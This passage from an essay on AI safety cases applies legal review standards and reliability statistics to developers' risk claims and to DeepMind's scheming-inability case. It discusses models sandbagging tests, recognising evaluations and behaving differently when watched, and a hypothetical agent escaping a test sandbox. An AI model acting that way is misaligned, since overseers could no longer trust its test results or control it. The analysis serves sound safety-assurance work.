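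A developer that hasn't analysed every use of its system still has several options. It can require confirmation before any irreversible change, whatever the use. It can restrict the setting, for instance by forbidding access to medical records, and check that customers comply. Or it can limit its claim to the uses it has analysed. But it can't assume the other uses carry no risk, because the author of a safety case bears the burden of proof.

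### A danger the regulator left out

A developer can also leave out a hazard that it knows about. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a US regulator, did this in a case that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006). The energy company PG&E had applied in December 2001 to store spent nuclear fuel in steel and concrete casks at its Diablo Canyon power plant in California. Local residents and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, asked the NRC to consider the environmental effects of a terrorist attack. The NRC refused, and its staff later issued a finding of no significant impact.

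The NRC argued that an attack was too remote and speculative to consider. The court replied that the NRC had offered no support for this and was meanwhile conducting a "top to bottom" review of security against the same threat. The NRC also argued that nobody could quantify the risk. The court said the NRC didn't need a probability to study how attackers might strike, where the site was vulnerable and what an attack might release, and that it already did such studies for other purposes.

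The NRC was right that the law did not require it to analyse the worst case, but the residents had asked for the range of likely effects. Finally, the NRC argued that a public process was the wrong place for security secrets. The court held that secrecy might change how the NRC heard evidence and published results but did not excuse it from doing the analysis. Judge Thomas concluded that the four reasons, alone or together, could not justify a categorical refusal. The ruling is consistent with State Farm, under which an agency is at fault if it ignores "an important aspect of the problem".

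AI developers could make the same four arguments about sabotage by a model or theft of its weights, and the court's answers would still apply. A developer who pays for monitoring against sabotage can hardly call sabotage too speculative to include in the safety case. Carlucci and colleagues suggest a compromise on secrecy, in which the developer publishes summary figures and gives an auditor the full data in confidence.

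The court left the NRC free to choose how to meet this duty and did not prejudge the result. The NRC wrote a supplemental assessment, and in *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2011) the same court rejected a challenge to it. In *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), the court held that the US Navy had met the same duty for a site in San Diego. Another appeals court, the Third Circuit, rejected the duty itself in 2009. Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) reports that the court disagreed with New Jersey's argument that the NRC must consider an airborne attack before relicensing the Oyster Creek power plant. The two courts were deciding what a statute requires of an agency. A developer who claims that the total risk is negligible is making a claim about every source of risk, so it needs to consider sabotage and theft whether or not a statute requires it.

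### Decisions made during development

Feakins and colleagues consider release tests insufficient on their own. Before running these tests, a developer has already decided which data to train on, whether to remove information about weapons, and whether to use a design whose reasoning people can't read. The tests may show that the resulting model is dangerous, but not whether the developer passed over a safer option. A reviewer needs to know that to judge whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

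Feakins and colleagues sketch their preferred kind of safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing an argument as a diagram. The top-level claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The diagram places two hazards below that claim: CBRN capabilities, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's goals while pursuing others. For each hazard, they call for evidence about controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

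A safety case can describe how a developer handles a model's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) capabilities as a series of decisions. The model learns about weapons from its training data, which is too large for the developer to clean completely. The developer therefore trains the model on people's ratings to discourage harmful answers. This training is imperfect, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Some risk remains, and a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. A reviewer can question each decision separately, which is hard to do if the developer reports only that the finished model refused 99% of dangerous requests.

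The sketch has gaps that a real safety case would need to fill. It covers only two of many hazards, so controlling both would not establish the top-level claim. Its evidence comes from published research on various models rather than from the records of a single model. Feakins and colleagues admit that deceptive alignment is less clearly defined than the other hazard. A developer can record what it did to prevent deception, but it is harder to say what evidence would show that those measures worked.

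### Harm before release

A safety case that starts at release also omits harm that a model causes during training or testing. Suppose the hypothetical developer tests the agent model's hacking skills in an environment meant to be isolated, but the agent gets out and breaks into another company's systems. A model can also cause harm before release when the developer's own staff use it. Carlucci and colleagues consider the risk of losing control especially acute when a model can change its developer's code and infrastructure, and perhaps how the developer trains and tests it.

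The agent is not doing a task for a customer in either case. If the hypothetical developer's claim covers only the 10 million tasks its agent does for users each year, incidents like these would not count against the claim, and the developer could truthfully report no severe incidents even if its agent broke into another company during a test.

To cover such incidents, the system description has to include the places where the developer trains and tests its models. The developer then has to provide evidence that the test environment is isolated and list in the hazard log the possibility that a model under test could affect outside systems. It also has to show that it would notice a breach in time to stop it. If staff review a test session only after it ends, they may discover a break-in too late to stop it, the kind of delay Carlucci and colleagues warned about.

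Some company rules apply before release. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. But a company relies partly on tests to find out whether a model has reached that level, and the tests themselves can cause harm. Before testing, the developer therefore needs safeguards strong enough for the most capable model it might plausibly have built.

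## Whether the reasons support the conclusion

A developer can describe its system accurately, list every hazard and still draw a conclusion that its evidence doesn't support. Suppose the hypothetical developer runs the agent model on 10,000 test tasks, sees no severe incident and concludes that the risk is below 1 in 100,000 per year. The model will do 10 million tasks in its first year, so the claim implies fewer than one severe incident per trillion tasks. The developer has to explain why the test tasks resemble real ones and how so few of them can provide evidence about so rare an event. An outsider can check for that explanation without rerunning the tests, much as an American judge checks an agency's reasons.

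### Airbags and seat belts

In *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, Pierce (2026) writes that courts have required agencies to reason properly for over a century, and that State Farm imposes a demanding version of this duty. The case began with a 1977 rule that required carmakers to fit passive restraints, which protect people in a crash without any action on their part. Carmakers could choose airbags or automatic seat belts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths and over 100,000 serious injuries a year.

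NHTSA had expected carmakers to put airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. By 1981, carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and owners could detach most of these belts and leave them off. NHTSA concluded that it could no longer predict a significant benefit from a rule that would cost about $1 billion, and withdrew it.

Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, wrote for the Supreme Court that NHTSA's withdrawal of its rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts was arbitrary. If people would detach the belts, that was a reason to stop accepting detachable belts, but not to give up on airbags, which NHTSA still considered effective. The agency's statement never discussed requiring airbags alone. All nine justices agreed on this point.

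The justices split five to four over the detachable belts. In surveys, drivers with automatic belts used them more than twice as often as drivers with manual ones. NHTSA discounted the surveys because the cars had a device that stopped them from starting with the belt undone, and because their buyers were not typical. White left that judgement to NHTSA's expertise, but he found it had overlooked the fact that an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until someone detaches it again, whereas a driver has to fasten a manual belt on every trip. Between 20% and 50% of motorists already wore belts sometimes, so inertia might increase belt use considerably. Justice Rehnquist replied for the four dissenters that NHTSA had acknowledged a probable small increase and judged it not worth the cost, an explanation he called adequate though "by no means a model".

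Judges who accept the same rule can therefore disagree about whether a thin explanation is enough, though they agreed easily when NHTSA had given none. A critic of a safety case will likewise find it easier to show that a reason is missing than to show that a stated reason is weak.

The carmakers also argued that "substantial uncertainty" about a rule's benefits was enough to withdraw it. White accepted that an agency may act on serious uncertainty if the record supports this and the agency explains its reasoning, but it can't just cite "substantial uncertainty". An AI developer who appeals to the immaturity of the science is in a weaker position than NHTSA, which decided not to impose a safety measure because it doubted the measure would work. If a developer doubts whether its model could kill people, it has no basis for calling the risk negligible.

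According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the Secretary of Transportation then adopted a standard that required passive restraints in all new cars, phased in over four years starting in September 1986. The Court had not ordered this. Rehnquist noted that NHTSA could still withdraw the whole rule if it gave a rational explanation.

### Questions for a safety case

White required an agency to examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". He also listed four grounds on which a court would normally find a rule arbitrary. Each can become a question about a safety case:

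| Ground in State Farm | Question for a safety case | How the hypothetical developer might fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider | Do any of the reasons have nothing to do with safety? | It accepts a hazard because a rival is about to release a similar model |
| The agency entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem | Does the case omit a serious hazard, or a safeguard the developer knows to be effective? | It drops a confirmation step that worked well in its last model and doesn't explain why |
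| The agency's explanation runs counter to the evidence before it | Do the developer's own results contradict the argument? | It relies on monitoring to catch wrongful deletions, although the monitor missed a third of them in a trial |
| The explanation is too implausible to reflect a difference in view or expertise | Could a competent specialist disagree and still find the reasoning respectable? | It infers the safety of a trillion tasks from 10,000, with no warrant |

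A safety case doesn't have to be perfect to answer these questions well. White did not expect NHTSA to consider every conceivable alternative, and faulted it for not considering airbags because they were already part of the rule it was withdrawing. He also wrote that a court will uphold an unclear decision if it can reasonably discern the agency's path. A developer may therefore write in plain prose and leave far-fetched objections unanswered. But a developer has a weaker claim to such leniency than an agency, so State Farm is best treated as a minimum standard, which a safety case can meet and still be wrong.

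US courts reviewing an agency's finding of no significant impact have applied a test that also suits claims of negligible risk. They have asked whether the agency identified the relevant environmental concerns, took a "hard look" at them and made a convincing case that the effects were insignificant. If the agency relied on safeguards to make the effects insignificant, it also had to show that the safeguards were sufficient.

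For the agent model, identifying the concern means listing the deletion of patient records as a hazard. Taking a hard look at it means finding out which hospitals keep backups and what their clerks ask the agent to do. A convincing case would then use those findings to derive the limit on that hazard's risk. The part about safeguards deserves the most attention because developers so often rely on them. If the developer says its monitoring stops 99 of every 100 incidents, it has to show how it got that figure. Evidence that the monitor exists, or that it worked on the examples used to build it, doesn't establish how well it will work in a hospital.

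### DeepMind's argument

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case which argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues set out the safety case's structure and tested whether its reasons support its conclusion.

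The argument has two branches. One concerns what severe harm requires. DeepMind claims that a model with unintended aims would need both stealth at the level of the most capable humans and at least basic situational awareness. Stealth here is the ability to act without its overseers noticing, and situational awareness is the ability to work out and use facts about its own setting. The other branch concerns what Gemini 2.5 Pro can do, and DeepMind claims that the model lacks at least one of these abilities. In symbols, with H for severe harm, S for stealth and A for situational awareness:

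- H requires S and A.
- The model lacks S or lacks A.
- Therefore the model cannot cause H.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the two premises. DeepMind only has to show that the model lacks one of the two abilities. It doesn't have to prove anything about the model's aims, which would be much harder.

The two chances of being right offer less protection than they appear to. Suppose DeepMind has a 10% chance of being wrong about stealth and the same chance of being wrong about situational awareness. If the errors are independent, the chance of both is 1%. But a model that deliberately did badly in the tests (sandbagging) could cause both errors. If sandbagging were the main source of error, the chance of both would be close to 10%.

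According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of the five stealth challenges and two of the 11 situational-awareness challenges, with 50 attempts allowed at each. The model never succeeded at eight of the situational-awareness challenges, and its best success rate on the other three was 42%. It did better at stealth, with success rates of about 44% and 35% on two challenges, which Google describes as similar to human performance, and low rates on the other three.

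The number of challenges counted as solved depends on where DeepMind put the pass mark. DeepMind counts two of the 11 situational-awareness challenges as solved, but if the model never succeeded at eight, it succeeded at least once at three. Barrett and colleagues report that DeepMind described its thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary". An arbitrary threshold does not make the scores wrong, but readers need to know why the pass mark corresponds to a dangerous level of ability.

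### What "therefore" has to carry

Google also concluded more broadly in *Gemini 2.5* that the model was "unlikely to pose significant risk of severe harm", because it found that the model had reached none of its critical capability levels. A model at one of these levels may pose a significant risk of severe harm without suitable safeguards. Google defines the levels for each of the four areas it tested: CBRN information, cybersecurity, machine-learning research, and deceptive alignment.

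To take that step, Google has to justify several assumptions. One is that the four areas cover the ways the model could cause severe harm, which is doubtful because they may not cover something like the mistaken deletion of hospital records. Another is that its findings show the model falls below the levels it defined. A model reaches the CBRN level if it can "significantly assist" a poorly resourced attacker and so substantially increase their ability to cause mass casualties. Google found that the model did not "consistently or completely" enable progress through the key bottleneck stages. But a model could assist an attacker significantly without helping completely or every time. Google may have had good reasons to treat the two descriptions as equivalent, but it needed to give them.

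The summary table is also worded with more certainty than the text. It records that the model had not reached the level for substantially faster AI development. In the text, Google writes "Likely no" and explains that it had no dedicated test for this level. It inferred the answer from a test of whether the model could automate research.

Google also ran the stealth and situational-awareness tests on a preview labelled 03-25, but its conclusion covers versions up to 06-17. It justifies this by setting alert thresholds well below the critical levels, so that a model below the alert threshold is unlikely to reach the critical level before the next round of tests. That argument is sensible if capabilities grow gradually. When the model crossed the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, Google followed its own rule by testing more often and speeding up work on its safeguards. A judge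 applying State Farm could easily follow that part of the reasoning.

### Terms and warrants

The six members of the review team each worked about one day a week for three months, about four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging structured safety arguments. Bloomfield helped develop it, so the paper's praise for the method isn't independent. Contact with DeepMind was limited. The company clarified its top-level claim before the project started and had a chance to comment on a draft of the paper.

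Barrett and colleagues found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", "top human-level stealth" or "basic situational awareness" precisely enough to test. They set their own threshold for severe harm at a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services with billions of users. The difference matters because an argument that justifies deployment to a small research team may be far too weak to justify deployment to staff who maintain Android.

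The wording of the conclusion also varied. In the abstract, DeepMind described the model as "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming, but in the diagram of the argument it claimed that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The second version omits "almost certainly". It also doesn't mention scheming, so it covers harm from mistakes that nobody tried to hide, although DeepMind had evidence only about scheming. DeepMind could easily fix this by narrowing the claim to scheming, but readers would then need to look elsewhere for assurance about other kinds of harm.

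DeepMind also cited evidence without explaining how it supported the claims. For example, it claimed that the test tasks reflect the stealth a model would need in real life, and cited the tasks themselves as evidence. The agency in the earlier example made the same mistake when it relied on a fish ladder tested with the wrong species. The tasks may be representative, but the safety case needs to include an argument that they are.

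### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

The claim that a model would need the stealth of the best humans to cause severe harm rests on an analogy with employees. According to Barrett and colleagues, DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. DeepMind labelled its evidence for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of assertion.

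Two counter-examples show that a change can cause great damage without exceptional stealth. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, the change went through a channel that could have very large effects, and the usual checks failed.

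The examples are imperfect because both were accidents and Knight Capital's loss was less than half the $1 billion that the reviewers had set as the threshold for severe harm. DeepMind could also reply that oversight deters people who intend harm, even if it misses honest mistakes. But its stated premise was that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the CrowdStrike outage alone refutes that. If ordinary checks can miss a disastrous change that nobody tried to hide, a saboteur may not need the skill of the best human deceivers to get past them.

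DeepMind's evidence for the other requirement, situational awareness, was also weaker than its description suggested. DeepMind called the evidence "expert consensus" and cited two sources. The reviewers found that one supports the claim that deliberate scheming requires some situational awareness, but doesn't set a minimum level. The other also discusses failures that require none, such as a model learning the wrong goal from its training.

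### Moderate and weak support

For each claim, the reviewers then asked whether the test scores would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They gave no figures because they considered the probabilities too subjective, but invented numbers can show how the method works. Suppose a model without stealth would fail the tests 90% of the time, and a model with stealth would fail them 15% of the time. Failure is then six times as likely without stealth, so someone who started with even odds and saw the model fail should become about 86% confident that it lacks stealth.

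Now suppose the tests leave out tools and memory that the model would have when deployed, so that a system capable of stealth when using them would still fail the tests 60% of the time. A system incapable of stealth is then only 1.5 times as likely to fail as one capable of it. The same person should be only 60% confident, although the test scores have not changed.

Barrett and colleagues reported their judgements in words:

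| Claim | Support for the stealth claim | Support for the situational-awareness claim |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks are a good guide to the real ability | Moderate | Weak |
| The model performs poorly on the tasks | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability that matters in deployment | Weak | Weak |

Nine of the 11 situational-awareness tests measured whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. A model might also fail because it gave up easily or used its tools badly, which would reveal little about its awareness. The reviewers thought that only two of the five stealth challenges meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. The two on which the model did best were weak evidence against the claim.

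DeepMind needs the claims in the bottom row because its conclusion, that the model cannot cause severe harm, is about the deployed system. Poor performance on a set of tasks matters only as a sign of what that system can do. The scores give the conclusion weak support, and it would be reasonable to worry less about Gemini 2.5 Pro after seeing them, but they are not enough to show that the model could not cause severe harm.

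### Three counter-cases

Barrett and colleagues collected their objections into three counter-cases, structured arguments that the safety case fails. In all three, they argue only that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion, not that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm.

The counter-case on testing contains six arguments, any of which would be enough if it were strong. The most damaging concerns sandbagging, where a model does badly on a test on purpose. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but did not rule it out. It could reply that a model with so little situational awareness would hardly know when to sandbag, but that argument would be circular because the evidence for the lack of awareness comes from the same tests. The reviewers also object that testing a system from the outside can't, on its own, give enough assurance for such a serious decision. This objection applies to every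 developer who relies mainly on tests.

In the counter-case on human oversight, the reviewers pointed out that DeepMind did not specify who reviews the model's work, who can stop it or how quickly. A model works faster than an employee and may produce more than anyone can check, and many copies may share the same flaw. DeepMind had raised several of these doubts itself. At the start, the reviewers also questioned whether this was an inability argument, as DeepMind called it, but they did not develop the point. If the model can't cause harm because people are watching it, the argument is partly a control argument, and DeepMind would need evidence that the watching works.

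The last counter-case is that DeepMind offered evidence about the model but none about the organisation around it. The reviewers wanted to know how the company controls changes between versions, protects the testing software from interference and makes sure that someone can overrule commercial pressure. Feakins and colleagues made a similar objection to cases built on release tests. The demand is fair, but even with evidence about its organisation, DeepMind would still have to defend or drop the premise that harm requires exceptional stealth.

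### A research paper or a reason to release?

Barrett and colleagues also call DeepMind's argument clearly presented and its tests thoughtful, and they commend the decision to open-source the tests. They consider DeepMind more open about the structure of its argument and some of its possible faults than most developers are when they publicly justify releasing a frontier model. They attribute the argument's shortcomings to the current state of the field. Their review was possible only because DeepMind had published enough to criticise, and they worry that such criticism might discourage other companies from publishing as much.

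The reviewers judged DeepMind's safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, but could not establish that DeepMind had used the case to make one. The company cited the case in the document that accompanied the model, while a later version of its safety framework described its approach to misalignment as exploratory. *Gemini 2.5* lists the stealth and situational-awareness tests among the evaluations that inform Google's release decisions. The test scores therefore probably reached the people who made the decision, but this doesn't show that anyone relied on the safety case's argument.

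Undefined terms and open objections are normal in a research paper, but if a company released a model because of an argument containing them, they are gaps in its justification for the release. A safety case should therefore state which decision it supports.

The limited contact also means the review cannot show that DeepMind had no better reasons than those it published. DeepMind may have done a hazard analysis, or defined its oversight in detail, without publishing it. The reviewers could still fairly conclude that the published reasons were inadequate, much as White refused to consider reasons for rejecting airbags that NHTSA itself had not given.

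### The same mistakes in older industries

Industries with longer experience of safety cases also produce arguments that don't support their conclusions. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) examined three real safety cases, two for European air traffic and one for a proposed radioactive waste store in Switzerland. Two of the researchers independently read each argument and marked faulty reasoning, then agreed on a combined list.

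| Safety case | Length examined | Found by reviewer A | Found by reviewer B | Combined total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically | 9 pages | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in clay | 22 pages | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing European airspace as a whole | 2 pages | 10 | 8 | 14 |

The totals should be interpreted with care. In the case for flying aircraft closer together, 15 of the 29 fallacies were repetitions of a single bad inference. Both air-traffic cases were preliminary, and the researchers chose all three cases partly because outsiders could follow them. They judged the arguments, not the safety of the systems, so a system may be safe even if a bad argument gives no reason to believe it is.

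Many of the errors came from evidence that did not bear on the claim. The case for closer flying included the claim that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Only one of the four supporting statements concerned validity. The other three were that various aspects of the training had been specified, but a company can specify a bad programme in detail. An AI developer makes the same mistake if it cites its safety framework, list of thresholds and review committee as evidence that a model is safe.

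The whole-airspace case contained a fallacy of composition. Its argument went from the safety of each region to the safety of the whole, but left out the handover of aircraft between controllers in neighboring regions. The calendar agent described earlier had a similar problem, since it leaked private information even though each of its three tools worked correctly.

Greenwell and colleagues used these findings and five general lists of fallacies to compile a list of 33 that apply to safety arguments. One is arguing from ignorance, which means treating a lack of evidence against a claim as proof of it. Their example is a company that declares its list of hazards complete because no evidence exists of any others. That reasoning is legitimate if the company can cite a sufficiently exhaustive search that found no others. So a developer's statement that "we found no sign of dangerous behaviour"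 may be a good reason or a fallacy, depending on how hard the developer looked and whether its methods would have found such behaviour if it existed.

One guide for safety engineers leaves out wishful thinking because it is very unlikely to appear explicitly in a safety argument, and the guide assumes that nobody writing one intends to deceive. Those assumptions suited its audience, but a reader of an AI developer's safety case should be slower to make them, since the developer profits from the conclusion.

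Even trained reviewers miss many flaws. In the case for closer flying, the two reviewers' lists had only four items in common, partly because one reviewer stopped marking a repeated inference after the first few times. Each also found two examples of ambiguous language, but not the same two. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016), in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, note that people still did such reviews by hand and that the expertise was expensive. A developer may save money by asking only one colleague to read its safety case, but it can't infer much if that colleague finds no flaws.

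## What tests can and cannot show

The best result a developer can get from testing a model for severe harm is to see none. Suppose the hypothetical developer has run 30,000 test tasks with its agent model and seen no severe incident. The highest incident rate that is still plausible after this result is far above the rate the developer has claimed.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that a single task causes a severe incident. The probability that one task passes safely is 1 − p. If the tasks are independent, the probability that all n of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians take as the upper bound the value of p at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

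(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure, and it is known as the rule of three.

After 30,000 clean tasks, the upper bound on the rate of severe incidents is 1 in 10,000 tasks. The agent will do 10 million tasks in its first year, so the result is compatible with up to 1,000 severe incidents that year. The developer has claimed fewer than one per trillion tasks. To support that claim by testing alone, it would need about 3 × 10¹² clean tasks, which would take customers 300,000 years to run at the first-year rate and would cost $30 billion even at one cent per task.

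The 95% figure means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean result would have had at most a 5% chance. The probability that the true rate is below the bound is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before testing.

The rule assumes that the test tasks are independent and representative of real ones. If the developer made its 30,000 tasks from 300 templates by changing names and dates, the variations may add almost no evidence. In the worst case, the developer has in effect run only 300 trials, so the bound is 1 in 100 and the result is compatible with as many as 100,000 incidents a year.

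The developer can reduce the number of tests by identifying which tasks are dangerous. If only ten tasks a year are dangerous, 3 million clean tests of that kind would support the limit of one in a million for each. A computer could run that many tests. The claim would then depend on the hazard analysis used to identify those ten tasks and to classify the other 9,999,990 as harmless.

### A million years of testing

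Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. Regulators wanted some equipment in civil aircraft to cause fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this demand was not extravagant, because even if the equipment met it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

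In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test such software, assuming a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take more than a million years on average to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

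Fixing each fault as it is found improves a system, but the faults that remain tend to be the rare ones, which take longer to find. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment in which programmers removed bugs from six programs one at a time. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. Extending that trend, they estimated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

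Littlewood and Strigini also showed that if a system has run for a time t without failing, someone with no other information should expect an even chance that it will fail within a further time t. The agent model does about 27,000 tasks a day, so after 30,000 test tasks without a severe incident, that person would expect an even chance of one within about 26 hours of release. Hardly anyone would accept that estimate, because people know other things about the agent, such as which commands it can't run. The developer's confidence then comes from this other knowledge, which the developer has to state in the safety case.

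In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their earlier work and wrote that its basic message was still valid. They denied having set a fixed limit on what tests can prove, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but as the number of tests grows, other doubts matter more, such as whether the test software works and whether it detects failures. They also wrote that a regulator can openly set a less demanding requirement, at least for a system's early life, instead of claiming more than the evidence supports, and treat this as a political decision about acceptable risk.

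### Adding what the developer already believes

Bayesian statistics can combine test results with earlier knowledge. The assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the tests (the prior), then updates these probabilities using the results. But nobody has grounds for a complete prior, and when the tests produce no failures, the answer depends heavily on the parts of the prior that the assessor made up.

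Conservative Bayesian inference requires assessors to state only the beliefs they can defend, then uses the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable answer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied it to self-driving cars. The classical method needs 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that the cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Under the conservative Bayesian method, an assessor who was already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than humans would need only 69 million, while one who was 10% confident would need 476 million.

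For clean tests, their result reduces to a short formula. Let p be the bound that the developer wants to prove and c the confidence it wants in that bound. Before testing, it has confidence θ that the true rate is no higher than some stricter goal, ε. The least favourable case is that a system that meets the goal only just meets it, and a system that misses the bound only just misses it, because clean tests then do least to tell the two apart. The number of clean trials needed is approximately:

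n ≈ ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

Suppose the hypothetical developer is 90% confident that the agent is a hundred times safer than it has claimed (p is 10⁻¹² and ε is 10⁻¹⁴). To reach 95% confidence in the claim, the developer needs about 750 billion clean tasks. If it had started 95% confident, it would need none. The 30,000 tasks it has run barely change its confidence in either case. At this level of risk, the conclusion comes almost entirely from the starting belief, so a reviewer should spend most of their time on the reasons for that belief.

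A convenient prior can hide how much the conclusion depends on it. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, considered software that must have about a 99% probability of handling its next 46 demands without failure. If the assessor starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough. When they kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, and assumed the worst case within each range, the number rose to 46,861. They also report earlier work in which small departures from independence between trials had a significant effect.

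### Whether the test measures the right ability

Even a million trials would be of little use if they measured something other than the ability that makes a model dangerous. Barrett and colleagues raised this doubt about DeepMind's situational-awareness tests, most of which checked much the same thing.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (September 2026) set out to measure how well models can tell a test from real use. The usual method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. They had six models each produce transcripts of real coding work and judge one another's. The scores should not have depended on which model wrote a transcript, but this accounted for 11.25% of their variation. All six judges rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as most like real use. The test was therefore partly measuring a reaction to writing style, which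 can change the models' ranking.

The researchers found this by changing something that should not affect the scores and checking whether it did. Nobody would have noticed it from the scores alone. The hypothetical developer could run similar checks by rewording its test tasks or reordering the files, and a safety case should report such checks.

### Drawing out the model's full ability

A model that passes a test of a dangerous ability has that ability, but one that fails may have it too, if the testers used poor instructions, too few attempts or the wrong tools. Getting a model to perform as well as it can is called elicitation. An inability argument has to establish an upper limit on what the model can do, and a failed test provides one only if the elicitation was good.

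Li and colleagues measured how much a model's test results depend on the choice of questions. Earlier researchers had picked five questions that worked well on one model and used them on all the others. When Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model separately, the measured ability rose by up to 0.08 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Questions that worked well on one model sometimes did little better than chance on another. For GPT-5.4, the old questions were about as good as the new ones, but nobody could have known that in advance.

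Anthropic ran into the same problem when it tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could time harmful actions strategically. According to *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's blog commentary on the model's system card, the test fell so far short of drawing out the model's full abilities that Anthropic lost confidence in the result, and it had no replacement test. Anthropic was right to admit this. A safety case that relied on that test would have had to drop it or justify the same claim another way.

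### When the model knows it is a test

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the rule of three bounds only its failure rate in situations it classifies as tests. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

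These scores show that models can recognise tests when asked, but not how often they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. Developers often look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than its predecessor, but both Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute found that it was good at distinguishing tests from real use. A developer that only counts mentions could therefore report progress even if its model is recognising tests more often.

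The evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which mentioning a test had little effect on how open-weight reasoning models behaved, and two that found an effect. In one of those two, awareness made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. In the other, models that reasoned about being tested took fewer covert actions.

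In a more direct experiment on Opus 4.6, which thezvi also describes, Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test and reran its behavioural tests. The model became modestly more likely to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse, with limited effects elsewhere. The original tests may therefore have made the model look somewhat safer than it is. Alternatively, those signals may also help the model detect misuse, in which case they would be just as active when it faced a real attacker.

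A modest effect may be tolerable for a claim of "very low" risk. The hypothetical developer can tolerate less, because an agent that misbehaves in one real task per million, and never in a test, would exceed the developer's limit by a factor of a million.

### Sandbagging

A model that sandbags produces the results that an inability argument needs.

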